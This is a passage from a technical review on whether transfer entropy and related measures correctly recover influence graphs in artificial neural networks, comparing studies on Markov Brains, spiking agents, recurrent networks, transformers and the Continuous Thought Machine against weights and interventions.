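To build the true influence map, the researchers traced each gate from its inputs to its output and ignored gates whose output never changes. A connection traced this way can still have no effect, for example if another gate that writes to the same neuron always outputs a 1. They therefore computed the next state of every neuron for all 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible states of the circuit, and kept only the sources that could change a neuron's next state.

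They then ran each circuit on every possible input, starting with all neurons at 0 and recording four snapshots per run. They computed pairwise transfer entropy from these recordings with one step of history, and counted any value above zero as a link. The table gives averages per circuit. The misses and the precision are calculated from the other figures.

| | Motion detection | Sound localization |
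|---|---|---|
| Snapshots in the recording | 64 | 20 |
| Real links found | 6.8 | 10.1 |
| Real links missed | about 2.5 | about 2.7 |
| False links | 19.0 | 45.1 |
| True positive rate | 73.1% | 78.7% |
| False positive rate | 7.7% | 18.5% |
| Precision | 26% | 18% |

Transfer entropy found about three-quarters of the real links, but most of the links it inferred were false. The false positive rates look low only because real links are rare. Of the 256 possible pairs, including each neuron paired with itself, only about 9 are real links in a motion circuit and 13 in a sound circuit. Raising the threshold above zero would remove some false links but could not recover missing ones.

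### Why the two tasks gave different results

Tehrani-Saleh and Adami removed gates one at a time to find which were essential, and counted an average of 5.2 in motion circuits and 7.1 in sound circuits. Using their table of logic gates, they estimated that transfer entropy would misjudge information flow by 0.25 bits per essential gate for motion and 0.34 for sound. Since no gate except XOR and its opposite has an error above 0.19 bits, those two must make up at least about 7% of the essential gates in motion circuits and 18% in sound circuits.

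This predicts more missed links in the sound circuits, but transfer entropy missed 21% of links there and 27% in the motion circuits. Inside a working circuit, a gate's inputs are not fair coin flips, and any imbalance can let transfer entropy detect an XOR input. The rule for counting links also matters. In the sound circuits, 22% of all pairs had a transfer entropy above zero, compared with 10% in the motion circuits, so a real link was more likely to be counted in the sound circuits, whatever its gate.

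The amount of data probably explains most of the difference in false links. Four snapshots per run contain three transitions, so there are 48 transitions in total for motion and only 15 for sound. By the formula given earlier for binned data, an unconnected pair would average about 0.03 bits with 48 transitions and 0.10 bits with 15. Some inferred links ran backwards, which Tehrani-Saleh and Adami attribute to accidental correlations in periodic signals. The starting state may also have contributed, because all the neurons begin every run at 0, which makes the step number within the run act as a shared signal.

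Recording for longer would not help, because the circuits are deterministic and the recordings already include every input. Longer histories would remove some false links but hide more real ones. Starting each circuit from many random states might work better, although setting those states is an intervention. The influence map covers 65,536 states, while the recording of a motion circuit contains at most 64, so some of the "missed" links may never operate during the task. If every neuron started at 0 or 1 independently of the others, the transfer entropy over the next step would approach zero for all unconnected pairs as the number of runs grew.

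The results also depend on how one draws the true map. The figures above come from the version published in 2020. In an earlier preprint by Tehrani-Saleh and Adami, transfer entropy found 13.1 real and 15.2 false links for motion, and 21.5 real and 34.4 false links for sound. Both versions report almost the same total number of inferred links, but judging by the hit rates, the preprint's influence map had about twice as many real links. The revision therefore seems to have changed the map more than it changed the transfer entropy results. It lowered precision from 46% to 26% for motion and from 38% to 18% for sound.

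### One-way influence in a chaotic network

Transfer entropy did better on a simpler question, which of two groups of units drives the other. Pakman, Nejatbakhsh and colleagues (2021), in *Estimating the Unique Information of Continuous Variables*, simulated a chaotic network with continuous activity. Three driver neurons follow the Rössler equations, a standard model of chaos, and feed into 100 others, whose activity Y changes at the rate

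−λY + 10 tanh( J₁X + J₂Y )

Here X is the activity of the drivers, and λ sets how fast Y decays. Every weight in J₁, from the drivers to the driven neurons, is 0.1. The weights in J₂, among the driven neurons, are random. No connections run back to the drivers.

The team analysed the three drivers and three of the driven neurons, treating the other 97 as unobserved. Transfer entropy recovered the network's effective connectivity, including the one-way influence between the groups, but the team presented the result as a map and did not count errors. Of the 30 ordered pairs, 19 have a direct connection and 11 do not, and 9 of those 11 run from a driven neuron back to a driver. The test therefore provides considerable evidence about direction between the groups but little about false links within them. All the driven neurons receive exactly the same signal from the drivers, which could create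 false links among them, but the test cannot reveal these because random weights connect every pair of driven neurons.

Pakman and colleagues also split transfer entropy into two parts:

TE(X→Y) = unique transfer + modified transfer

This is the partial information decomposition described earlier, with the target's own past as the second source. *Unique transfer* is the source's unique information about the target's next state, and this information does not depend on the target's current state. *Modified transfer* is the synergy between the two pasts, so it depends on the target's current state. The team estimated the two parts separately, and their sum matched the transfer entropy apart from estimation bias.

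All the transfer from drivers to driven neurons was of the modified kind, possibly just because the driven neurons change slowly. A slow neuron keeps most of its old value and adds a small input, so the input alone predicts almost nothing about the neuron's next value but accounts for much of the change once the old value is known. For Gaussian variables, a formula in the paper shows that unique transfer is zero whenever the target's next value correlates more strongly with its own past than with the source. Any sufficiently slow unit will therefore appear to modify its input even if it only adds it to its current state, so the result need not mean that the driven neurons combine the two in a more complicated way.

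Pakman and colleagues also trained small tanh networks with five recurrent units on a harder version of XOR. The inputs were points from 4 to 10 clusters arranged around a circle, with neighbouring clusters in opposite classes. The network received a point at the first step and had to output its class ten steps later. Networks with the same design and training solved the task in different ways. In some, a single unit identified a large part of one class by itself and so had a lot of unique information about the output. Others relied more on synergy between units. A pairwise graph would be more likely to miss the important units in these networks, and a network's design does not show which kind it is. They did not test this by inferring a graph for these networks or silencing units.

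### Graphs that change with the task and the outcome

Candadai Vasu and Izquierdo (2017), in *Evolution and Analysis of Embodied Spiking Neural Networks Reveals Task-Specific Clusters*, found that the inferred graph of a network with fixed wiring can change greatly from one input to another. They evolved simulated agents that move left and right to catch falling circles and avoid falling lines. Seven distance sensors feed one to six spiking neurons, all connected to one another, which control two motor neurons. No agent with a single spiking neuron could do the task, but two were enough.

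The best agent with three spiking neurons had two inhibitory neurons and one excitatory neuron. Candadai Vasu and Izquierdo computed transfer entropy among the three neurons for each of 48 trials, half with circles and half with lines. When the agent caught a circle, the resulting graph connected all three neurons. When the agent avoided a line, the excitatory neuron never fired and so had no links. A clustering algorithm given only the 48 graphs separated the circle trials from the line trials perfectly.

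Other agents showed the same pattern to different degrees. Every agent whose graph separated the tasks completely performed well, but some agents performed well without any such separation.

This is good evidence that the inferred graph reflects what the network is doing, but not that its arrows are correct. The study did not compare the graphs with a true influence map. Every neuron also connects to every other, so false links can't be counted by checking for connections that don't exist. The sensors feed all the neurons at once, which is a common mode, and one neuron can also affect the others by moving the agent and so changing what the sensors register.

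The silent neuron's links are missing in line trials partly because the network was only observed. Forcing that neuron to fire would probably change the activity of the other two.

Differences between trials also mattered in *Can multivariate Granger causality detect directed connectivity* (Asadpour and Wong-Lin, 2024), which tested multivariate Granger causality, the linear counterpart of transfer entropy, on a model of decision-making. The analysis of each pair of units conditioned on all the other recorded units. Of the network's six units, two collect evidence for a left or right choice, two produce the movement, one inhibits and one tracks uncertainty. The model includes noise, so it sometimes chooses wrongly.

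Asadpour and Wong-Lin simulated 2,000 trials at each level of difficulty and analysed short windows of activity, because the statistics change as a decision develops. They tried windows of 75 milliseconds and of 100 to 400 milliseconds in steps of 50. Windows shorter than 75 milliseconds contained too little data to fit the model. The 100-millisecond window gave the best results, and longer windows missed connections that it revealed.

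Transfer entropy detected connections best when the decision was hard, with the evidence for the two sides differing by less than 4%. Easy decisions left some units almost inactive, so it could not detect their connections.

The graphs differed between correct and error trials. After the stimulus appeared, the links between the inhibitory and uncertainty units had a Granger causality below 0.5 in correct trials and about 1.9 in error trials. Both units also had stronger links to the evidence unit for the side the network did not choose. Around the moment of decision, links from the right-hand evidence unit to the left-hand evidence unit and to the right-hand movement unit appeared only in correct trials, where the network had chosen the right-hand side. A link from the inhibitory unit to the left-hand evidence unit appeared only in error trials.

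Combining the graphs from both outcomes and both periods recovered most of the original connections. Some were still missing because their units were not active enough. The combined graph also had false links, mostly where one unit influenced another through a third.

Conditioning on the other units should in principle have removed those indirect links. It may have failed because the linear model did not match the network's dynamics, the problem that Das and Fiete identified. Smoothing the data with a 50-millisecond moving average may also have contributed, since it blurs the order of events within a 100-millisecond window.

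The result is also somewhat optimistic, because the researchers knew the wiring when they judged which windows and trials worked. An analyst without that knowledge would see several different graphs, with no obvious way to choose between them. Combining the links from every graph is more likely to include the real ones, but it also accumulates false ones.

### Disturbing the network to check the measure

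*Neuroevolution gives rise to more focused information transfer compared to backpropagation* (Hintze and Adami, 2022) describes the test that comes closest to using an ordinary trained network. Hintze and Adami used the basic recurrent design with 16 tanh units and tested whether transfer entropy between two units reveals how important the weight between them is.

The networks had to identify a block as small or large, bright or dark, and on the left or right. The block appeared for two of four time steps, starting at one of three possible times, which gives 24 input sequences. Hintze and Adami trained 50 networks by backpropagation and evolved another 50 with a genetic algorithm, and all 100 performed the task perfectly.

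They split each unit's activity into two levels at its median and computed transfer entropy with one step of history. To measure a weight's importance, they added a random amount to it at every step, gradually increased the maximum from 0 to 4, and recorded how much the network's performance fell.

Transfer entropy did not correlate with importance, regardless of how the networks had been trained. Hintze and Adami then tested whether groups of units might carry the information together. They measured transfer entropy from sets of up to 15 units to a single target and disturbed all the weights from the set to the target at once. They still found no correlation at any set size.

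The pairwise result gives good reason not to treat a strong arrow as a sign that a connection is important for the task. It is weaker evidence about whether the arrows show influence, because one unit may strongly affect another without changing the network's answer, for instance if other units carry the same information. All the units also respond to the same block, and the analysis did not remove the effect of this shared input, so part of the transfer entropy may come from it.

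The results for large sets are much less informative. Fifteen units with two levels each have 32,768 possible joint states, but 24 sequences of four steps provide fewer than 100 transitions. Nearly every joint state in such a recording is likely to be unique, so the set seems to predict its target almost perfectly whether or not it has any influence.

Silencing units is a more drastic test than disturbing weights, and it worked better for a different measure. Hintze, Najam and Schossau (2025), in *Identifying Information-Transfer Nodes in a Recurrent Neural Network Reveals Dynamic Representations*, looked for *information relays*, which are units that carry information from a network's input to its output. Their measure is based on mutual information, not transfer entropy, and it produces no arrows between units. For a set of units R, with 0 standing for all the other units in the layer,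 the relay information is

I( input ; output ; R | 0 )

This is the information that the input, the output and the units in R all share, given the state of the remaining units. Testing every subset of the 12 units would take 4,096 calculations. The team instead started with all 12 and repeatedly removed the unit that contributed least, which takes fewer than 80.

Earlier, *Detecting Information Relays in Deep Neural Networks* (Hintze and Adami, 2023) tested this measure on a network in which it was already known which hidden units served which digit. The network combined ten smaller ones, each trained to recognise one handwritten digit with two hidden units. The measure correctly identified which of the 20 hidden units served which digit. The network was not recurrent, so the test did not involve the order of events over time.

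For the recurrent test, Hintze and colleagues trained plain tanh networks, GRUs and LSTMs with 12 recurrent units each. In one task the networks had to remember three separate bits, and in the other they had to remember the direction, size and brightness of a moving block. The team trained 20 networks to at least 98% accuracy for each combination of task, network type and delay before the answer.

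They then set chosen units to zero once the network had received all its input. Silencing the units that relayed one item, such as the block's size, reduced accuracy for that item more than for the other two. This held for all three designs and both tasks. Silencing units that the measure had not identified had little effect.

Knockouts can mislead, however. Hintze and Adami point out that silencing one of two units that store the same information may change nothing. Disturbing a unit that carries no information may still disrupt the output. Zero is also not a neutral value for a unit whose activity is normally well above or below it.

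Tracking the relays over time showed a difference between architectures that matters for transfer entropy. In GRUs and LSTMs, information settled within about three steps and then stayed in the same units. In the plain networks, it often moved from unit to unit at every step, mainly when training had always used the same delay. Networks trained with varying delays kept it in the same units more consistently.

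If information moves between units during a run, the pattern of influence probably changes too, and pooling all the time steps would blur the graph. Estimating transfer entropy across runs at each time step, as described earlier, would avoid this. If information stays in one unit, that unit's own past predicts its next state, so transfer entropy into it is low. A unit that stores information can therefore be essential to the network's memory and still have few arrows in the graph.

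These knockouts measured the effect on the network's answers. Checking an inferred graph would require a small change to the experiment, which none of these studies made. The experimenter would silence one unit for a single step and record how every other unit responds at the next step. Repeating this for all 12 units would give the complete one-step influence graph for that input.

### How the tests compare

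The tests differ too much in their measures and standards of truth for an average score to mean anything.

| Network | Units analysed | Noise | Standard of truth | Shared activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markov Brains | 16 | None | Map built from gates and connections | Shared input, not removed |
| Chaotic rate network | 6 of 103 | None | Known wiring | Shared drive, not removed |
| Decision network | 6 | Yes | Known wiring | Partly removed by conditioning on the other units |
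| Spiking agents | Up to 6 | None | None for the arrows | Shared sensors, not removed |
| Trained and evolved tanh networks | 16 | None in the recordings | Loss of performance when weights change | Shared input, not removed |
| Plain networks, GRUs and LSTMs with relays | 12 | None | Loss of accuracy when units are silenced | The input is part of the measure |

Only the Markov Brain study counted transfer entropy's hits and false alarms against a map of influence. It used pairwise estimates and very short recordings, without a significance test, so its low precision is not a fair estimate of what a careful multivariate analysis could achieve. The results for the chaotic network and the decision network were better, but they do not include error counts.

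None of the six tests conditioned on global activity. The test on the decision network came closest, but it conditioned on each of the other units separately, which is a stronger correction than conditioning on their average.

An analyst also could not simply add global activity to an analysis of the existing data. In a Markov Brain, the average of the 14 neurons other than the source and target can take 15 values. Combined with the states of the source and target and the target's next state, that makes 120 possible combinations, but the recordings contain at most 48 transitions. In an agent with three spiking neurons, the average of the others is just the activity of the third neuron.

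A useful test would need a larger trained network, perhaps 100 units, with some weights fixed at zero during training so that those connections are known to be absent. The inputs would have to vary enough to fill a long recording. The experimenter could then silence each unit in turn to obtain the influence graph, and compare it with graphs inferred from transfer entropy with and without conditioning on global activity.

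## Graphs drawn from trained AI models, and how interventions can check them

No published study appears to have recovered a transfer entropy graph from a large trained recurrent model and scored it against the model's weights. Researchers have applied transfer entropy to other trained networks, but mostly to improve a model or describe its activity, without checking whether individual arrows were correct.

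### Feedback connections in an image classifier

One early use of transfer entropy was to decide where to add feedback to a network. In *Transfer entropy-based feedback improves performance in artificial neural networks*, Herzog, Tetzlaff and Wörgötter (2017) trained AlexNet, an image classifier in which activity passes only forwards, to sort small photographs into ten classes. They recorded which of 1,280 nodes responded to each image and computed transfer entropy from each node to the nodes it feeds in later layers. Where the value was below a threshold, they added a weak connection back from the later node to the earlier one, making it stronger the further apart the layers were. Accuracy rose from 85.5% to 94.6% with no further training.

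Accuracy depended on how the feedback was arranged. Shuffling all the feedback weights lowered accuracy to 18.3%, and giving every feedback connection the same weight raised it to 87.1% at best. But these controls measured how well the network classified images, not whether transfer entropy found real influence.

The choice of time step makes that doubtful. Each time step in this analysis is the move from one image to the next, and a feed-forward network carries nothing over between images. If the images come in random order, the published formula should give zero for every pair of nodes. Herzog and colleagues report an average of 0.8, so something other than influence between nodes must explain it.

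Herzog's group later narrowed the feedback to about 3.5% of all possible connections, according to *Learning in Convolutional Neural Networks Accelerated by Transfer Entropy* (2024). That paper builds the feedback into training. In *Transfer Entropy in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), Andonie, Caţaron and Moldovan present transfer entropy as a way both to train networks more efficiently and to analyse them.

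### The topology of trained spiking networks

*Time Series Analysis of Spiking Neural Systems via Transfer Entropy* (Peek, Pritam and colleagues, 2025) came closer to mapping a trained recurrent network. It combined transfer entropy with *persistent homology*, a method that adds a graph's arrows from strongest to weakest and counts the loops and higher-dimensional holes that appear and later fill in.

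Their first network had 64 spiking neurons, all connected to one another. They trained it to compute AND, OR or XOR on two input bits, with three more inputs to select the gate. They then froze the weights, ran 4,096 test examples of 20 time steps each, and drew a pairwise graph for every example. The graphs for XOR had more high-dimensional holes than those for AND and OR, and varied more between examples. In a second experiment, 64-neuron networks classified handwritten digits over 100 time steps, and noisier images produced more holes.

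The team could have compared these graphs with the weights, but used only the spikes so that the method would also suit systems whose wiring is unknown. The graphs could not have matched the wiring anyway, because the team kept only the stronger direction for each pair of neurons. That leaves at most 2,016 arrows, while the network has 4,032 directed connections between different neurons.

Short recordings are a more serious problem. Twenty time steps contain only 19 transitions. By the earlier formula for binned data, the transfer entropy between two unconnected, active neurons would then average about 0.08 bits, even with one step of history. A neuron that never fires has a transfer entropy of zero. More firing can therefore add spurious links and holes even when the neurons' influence on one another hasn't changed.

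Peek and colleagues partly addressed this in one version of the digit experiment, where they moved white pixels around instead of adding them. The number of holes still grew with the noise, which rules out total input as the explanation, but the network's own firing rate may still have changed. They report no comparison with surrogate data, which could have tested whether firing rate explained the growth.

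### When layer depth stands in for time

A recurrent network applies the same weights at every step, whereas a transformer passes each token through a stack of layers with different weights. An analyst can therefore treat a transformer's depth as time and ask whether a component in an early layer carries information about one in a later layer.

Barham (2025), in *Examining Information Flows Within Transformer Models Using Transfer Entropy*, a doctoral dissertation at the University of Central Florida, proposes mapping flows between a transformer's components and answers criticisms of the measure. Its abstract reports no comparison with weights or interventions. *Information Plane Analysis Visualization in Deep Learning via Transfer Entropy* (2024) uses whole layers as the nodes. A formula for individual components appears in Mechanistic Validity's *C03 — Transfer Entropy*, a web page on methods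 for analysing circuits in AI models:

TE(X→Y) = H( Y(ℓ+k) | Y(ℓ+k−1) ) − H( Y(ℓ+k) | Y(ℓ+k−1), X(ℓ) )

Here ℓ is the source's layer and k is the number of layers between source and target. The formula resembles Schreiber's but differs in several ways.

The analyst can't pool data across layers, because each layer follows a different rule. Each pair of layers needs a separate estimate, using data from many tokens. The target may also have no past to condition on. For example, an attention head, one of the components that move information between tokens, exists in only one layer. Transfer entropy then reduces to mutual information. The architecture already gives the direction, since a later layer cannot affect an earlier one while the model processes the same token.

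Transfer entropy can still suggest that one unit drives another when the two only share an input. Most transformers have a *residual stream*, a running total for each token that every layer reads and adds to. Suppose this stream carries a feature equally likely to be 0 or 1. Head A in layer 1 copies the feature to a place that head B in layer 3 never reads, and B copies the feature directly from the stream. Transfer entropy from A to B is 1 bit, but silencing A would leave B unchanged. Mechanistic Validity presents transfer entropy as a way to tell transmission from correlation, but the measure cannot distinguish them in this case.

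Conditioning on the residual stream doesn't solve the problem. Everything A sends to B passes through the stream, so conditioning on the stream just before B removes real links along with false ones. Conditioning on it just before A (at every token position) also fails, because the stream then fully determines A's output, which can add no information. The script that Mechanistic Validity offers for this measure actually performs an intervention. It changes one component and records how the change spreads, which would correctly show no link from A to B.

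### A processor that engineers already understand

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested neuroscience methods on a system whose parts and wiring were all known. They used a simulation of the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I, with all 3,510 of its transistors, and treated three video games as its "behaviours".

They averaged the transistors' switching within several areas of the chip, smoothed the averages, and applied conditional Granger causality. Some arrows were right, including those from the registers to the accumulator and from the decoders to the status bits. But the graph for *Donkey Kong* linked two parts of the decoder that work independently, and the graph for *Pitfall* omitted the accumulator's real influence on the registers.

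The test used areas of the chip rather than single transistors, and the paper gives no error rates, so the results are weak evidence of how accurate a unit-level graph would be. Smoothing may have caused errors by blurring the order of events. The clock may also have caused errors, because it times the whole chip and so acts as a shared signal. A separate analysis of all the transistors found a component of their activity that closely followed the clock.

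The kind of activity matters too. *Robustness and fault tolerance make brains harder to study* describes a model of a small, well-mapped circuit in which Granger analysis found the correct connection between two neurons when their activity was irregular. The paper contrasts this with the circuit's normal rhythmic activity.

### What traces, weights and interventions can establish

The owner of an artificial network can usually choose among three kinds of evidence:

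| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Traces alone | Which units help to predict which others on the recorded inputs | Whether a link comes from influence or from a common driver |
| Weights and traces | The wiring, and the effect of any small change at each step | The effect of large changes |
| Interventions | The effect of a chosen change on the other units and on the answer | Effects that redundancy hides, and changes nobody has tried |

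An analyst who has the weights and traces can compute a *linearised update matrix* J at every step. For the basic recurrent network, its entries are the one-step influences given earlier. Multiplying the matrices for successive steps gives the influence over several steps, including every indirect route. Unlike transfer entropy, this calculation doesn't require a long recording or a significance test, and a shared input cannot create a false entry.

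The usual interventions are *ablation*, which sets a unit's activity to zero or to its average, and *activation patching*, which runs the network on one input while replacing a unit's activity with the activity it had on another input. Neither requires reading the weights, and a developer could offer both through a programming interface.

These methods can disagree even about a single tanh unit. Suppose the unit's total input is 6, with 3 coming from each of two sources. The linearised matrix predicts that silencing one source would lower the unit's activity by 0.00007. The actual fall is 0.005, because the slope of tanh increases as the input falls. Silencing both sources lowers the activity from almost 1 to 0. Either source alone can keep the unit saturated, so only the joint ablation shows how much the unit depends on them.

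Redundancy of this kind is common in larger models. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper on false findings about how AI models work, lists cases where ablation changes nothing because other pathways compensate. It also warns that activation patching results depend on the experiment's design, and that patching can activate a pathway the model was not using.

A large effect can also mislead. When Jonas and Kording removed transistors one at a time, 1,565 removals had no effect and 1,560 stopped all three games. Some removals stopped only one game, such as *Donkey Kong*, even though no transistor is specialised for that game. This is another reason to check arrows using the one-step responses described earlier.

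### The Continuous Thought Machine as a test case

The Continuous Thought Machine, a recurrent network from the company Sakana AI, would make an interesting test case because correlations between its neurons are part of how it computes. Darlow, Regan and colleagues (2025) describe the design in *Continuous Thought Machines* and released trained versions. The network processes a single input, such as an image, over a series of internal steps called ticks, with up to 50 ticks in their image classifier.

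At each tick, a network f combines the activity z of all the neurons with o, the information that attention has just read from the image. This gives every neuron an incoming signal:

a(t) = f( z(t), o(t) )

Each neuron i then applies its own small network gᵢ to its last M incoming signals, where values of M from 10 to 100 worked well:

zᵢ(t+1) = gᵢ( aᵢ(t−M+1), …, aᵢ(t) )

Finally, the model measures how far pairs of neurons have been active together. Without any decay of older ticks, this *synchronization* is

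Sᵢⱼ(t) = [ zᵢ(1) zⱼ(1) + … + zᵢ(t) zⱼ(t) ] / √t

The model computes its answer from a random selection of these pairs and uses another selection to determine where it attends next. It can learn to give older ticks less weight, but in the image classifier it did so to a meaningful degree for only 3 of 8,196 output pairs. *Continuous Memory Machines* (2026) likewise describes synchronization as the model's internal state.

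To draw the inferred graph, an analyst would record z, a and o for thousands of images. Every run starts from the same learned state and changes from there, so the traces are not stationary. The analyst should therefore estimate transfer entropy across images at each tick. The incoming signal aᵢ(t) is a better target than the activity zᵢ(t+1), which also depends on signals from many ticks ago.

Attention produces a common mode because its output, o(t), reaches every neuron. Conditioning on o(t) would remove false links that come from the image. But it would also hide some real influence, because the neurons' synchronization helps choose what attention reads, and one neuron can influence another by this route.

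Conditioning on global activity has a more specific cost. Averaging the synchronization formula over all pairs, including each neuron with itself, gives

average of Sᵢⱼ(t) = [ G(1)² + … + G(t)² ] / √t

Global activity at every tick therefore determines the average synchronization exactly. Conditioning on global activity removes any influence that works through this average, and subtracting it from the traces makes the average zero. If the model uses the average synchronization to steer attention or choose an answer, either correction deletes part of the computation from the graph.

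To find out whether that matters for the model's answer, the analyst can subtract global activity from the recorded traces, recompute the synchronization values, and feed them to the model's output layer. If the answers barely change, the output depends little on global activity. If accuracy drops sharply, the analyst should also train a new output layer on the corrected values, since the old one may fail only because it wasn't trained on values like these.

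Checking the graph against the weights takes more than reading a table, because f has several layers and no single weight connects neuron j to neuron i. The right comparison is the derivative

Jᵢⱼ(t) = ∂aᵢ(t) / ∂zⱼ(t)

which standard software can compute from the weights and a recorded run. It has one part that passes directly through f and another that passes through attention. The analyst can average its size over images, rank the pairs, and see whether the pairs with the highest transfer entropy also rank near the top.

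Adding noise allows a stricter test. Suppose the experimenter adds independent noise of the same small variance to every activity and every incoming signal, then conditions on the state before the noise and on the other neurons' present activity. The analyst must leave o(t) out of the condition here, because it could reveal the source's noise. By the earlier formula, transfer entropy from j to i should be the average of ½ ln( 1 + Jᵢⱼ² ) nats. A graph could rank the links correctly and still fail this test, because the formula predicts the actual transfer entropy values.

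### Are single units the right nodes?

Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) give a reason to doubt it in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*. They trained recurrent networks on 11 cognitive tasks and looked for a *double dissociation* between two of the tasks, in which removing one part of the network harms only the first task and removing another part harms only the second.

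They tried removing sets of units and also *subspaces*, which are patterns of activity spread over many units. To remove a subspace, they applied a learned transformation Q to the network's state, set some of the new coordinates to zero, and transformed the state back, repeating this at every time step. The table gives their index of double dissociation for networks with two activation functions:

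| What they removed | Softplus network | Tanh network |
|---|---|---|
| Units, grouped by how their activity varied with the task | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Subspaces found by rotating the coordinates | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Subspaces found by a more general linear transformation | 0.70 | 0.47 |

In the tanh network, a graph with units as nodes would miss a division that matters for what the network does. But the experiment did not measure influence between the subspaces, and these figures come from only one pair of dissimilar tasks.

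The choice of nodes can also change the direction of the arrows. Suppose a network has two hidden quantities. The first, u, takes a fresh random value with variance 1 at every step, and the second, v, equals the previous value of u plus noise of variance 1. Transfer entropy is 0.5 bits from u to v and zero in reverse. Now suppose the network stores them in two units as mixtures:

x = (u + v) / √2 and y = (u − v) / √2

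With one step of history, transfer entropy between the units is 0.21 bits in both directions. The two-way graph is correct in that changing either unit changes the other, but it doesn't show that the system has one driver and one follower.

Transfer entropy can identify connections between groups of neurons even when it fails for single neurons. In a master's thesis on simulated networks, *Using Transfer Entropy to Understand Information Flow and Connectivity in Neural Networks*, Zheng (2022) found that transfer entropy matched the wiring in a simple firing-rate model. In "balanced" spiking networks, however, a connection between two neurons did not predict transfer between them. When Zheng treated a sample of neurons from each cluster as a single source or target, multivariate transfer entropy correctly identified which cluster projected to which.

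Global activity is a subspace, the direction in which all units rise equally. Subtracting it from the traces has the same effect on the recording as ablating that direction. If a task's subspace overlaps with that direction, the subtraction also removes some of the task's activity.

An analyst who uses subspaces as nodes can still check the graph against the weights, because the linearised update matrix in the new coordinates is Q J Q⁻¹. But Saha and colleagues needed each task's correct answers to find Q, and a different Q gives a different graph. The analyst should therefore choose Q on one set of runs and test the graph on another.

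### Controls with random networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Because the standard analyses did not correct for the number of tests, they showed areas that seemed to respond to the people's emotions.

The paper argues that research on AI models has similar problems. It describes several methods that give plausible explanations of networks with random weights. In its example, a simple classifier reading the activity of an untrained language model could predict to some extent whether a film review was positive. Correcting for multiple tests removes only the easiest cases. In others, the effect is well above chance but no larger than in a random network.

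It recommends repeating an analysis on randomised versions of the model. If the trained network scores higher than all 20 randomised versions, the p-value is 1/21, just below 0.05.

An untrained network is a useful control for claims about what training produced, such as a hub, a module or the extra holes that Peek and colleagues found for XOR. Arrows in its transfer entropy graph may still be correct, because its random weights are real connections. Peek and colleagues used different selector inputs for their three gates, so even an untrained network might produce different graphs for each gate.

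Shuffling each neuron's spikes in time tests a different explanation, because it preserves how often the neuron fires. If the XOR graphs still had more holes after shuffling, firing rates alone could explain the result. But shuffling still can't show which arrows come from a common mode.

To isolate the effect of a shared input, the experimenter can run two copies of the network on the same input, each with its own added noise, and record the source unit in one copy and the target unit in the other. The copies cannot affect each other, so any link found between them is false. Without the noise, the copies may settle into identical activity, which would make the false links look just like real ones.

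Planting a link, as Papadopoulos and Psannis did, tests whether the method can find real influence. The experimenter picks two units with little influence on each other and adds a small multiple of the source's activity to the target's input at the next step. The graph should then show a new arrow from source to target, and repeating the test with weaker links shows where detection fails. In the ideal linear case, with 100 units, 10,000 time steps and a Bonferroni correction, the smallest detectable weight is about 0.05. If the arrow appears in a trained network's graph only when the planted weight reaches 0.3, a missing arrow elsewhere in that graph is not evidence that weaker influence is absent.
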